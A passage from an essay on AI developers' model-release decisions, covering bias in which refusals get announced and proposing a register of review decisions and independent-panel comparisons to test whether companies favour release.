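Announced refusals are also an unrepresentative sample, because companies have more reason to publicise a decision that makes them look responsible or that journalists have already discovered. Google DeepMind and Microsoft do not appear among the three cases, but their absence is not evidence of how careful they were.

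Approvals are visible but hard to judge by their outcomes. If Astra causes no serious harm for a year, OpenAI may have been right about its safeguards or may have been lucky. A serious incident would not prove that the decision was unreasonable, because accepting a small risk means that the harm will sometimes occur.

### What disclosure would settle the dispute

The missing information is mostly a complete list of decisions. Each developer could keep a register of every model that reached a formal review, including those meant only for internal use, and record:

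- when staff, partners and the public first received access;
- the criterion and the minimum result, with the date on which the company set them;
- the advisory group's recommendation and any dissent;
- who decided, and whether anyone overruled them;
- the outcome, any conditions, and the reasons, including commercial or political ones.

The most useful entry would be the advisory group's recommendation. If a company's leaders overruled the group four times in three years, each time to release a system, that would be strong evidence that outside control is needed. If they overruled it mainly to delay a release, the critics' case would be weaker. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because the group might have learnt to recommend what the company's leaders wanted.

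A more direct test would give the same files to outside panels before the company announced its decision. Reasonable people disagree about difficult cases, so the developer's rate of agreement with the panels should be compared with the panels' rate of agreement with each other. If two independent panels agree 90% of the time and the developer agrees with them about as often, its conflict of interest is probably doing little harm. If the developer agrees only 70% of the time and nearly all the differences favour release, the test has found the bias that critics suspect. Distinguishing those two rates reliably would take roughly 60 decisions, so several companies would need to take part.

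Developers would object to publishing all this at once. A full account of why a model failed might show attackers what to look for or reveal plans to competitors, and advisers might write less frankly if they expected journalists to read their notes. Companies could give the complete register to an auditor immediately, then publish the totals each year and the details once they were no longer sensitive. Even the totals would help, because the public currently cannot find out how many models each company has considered, how many it has refused, and how often its leaders have rejected safety advice.
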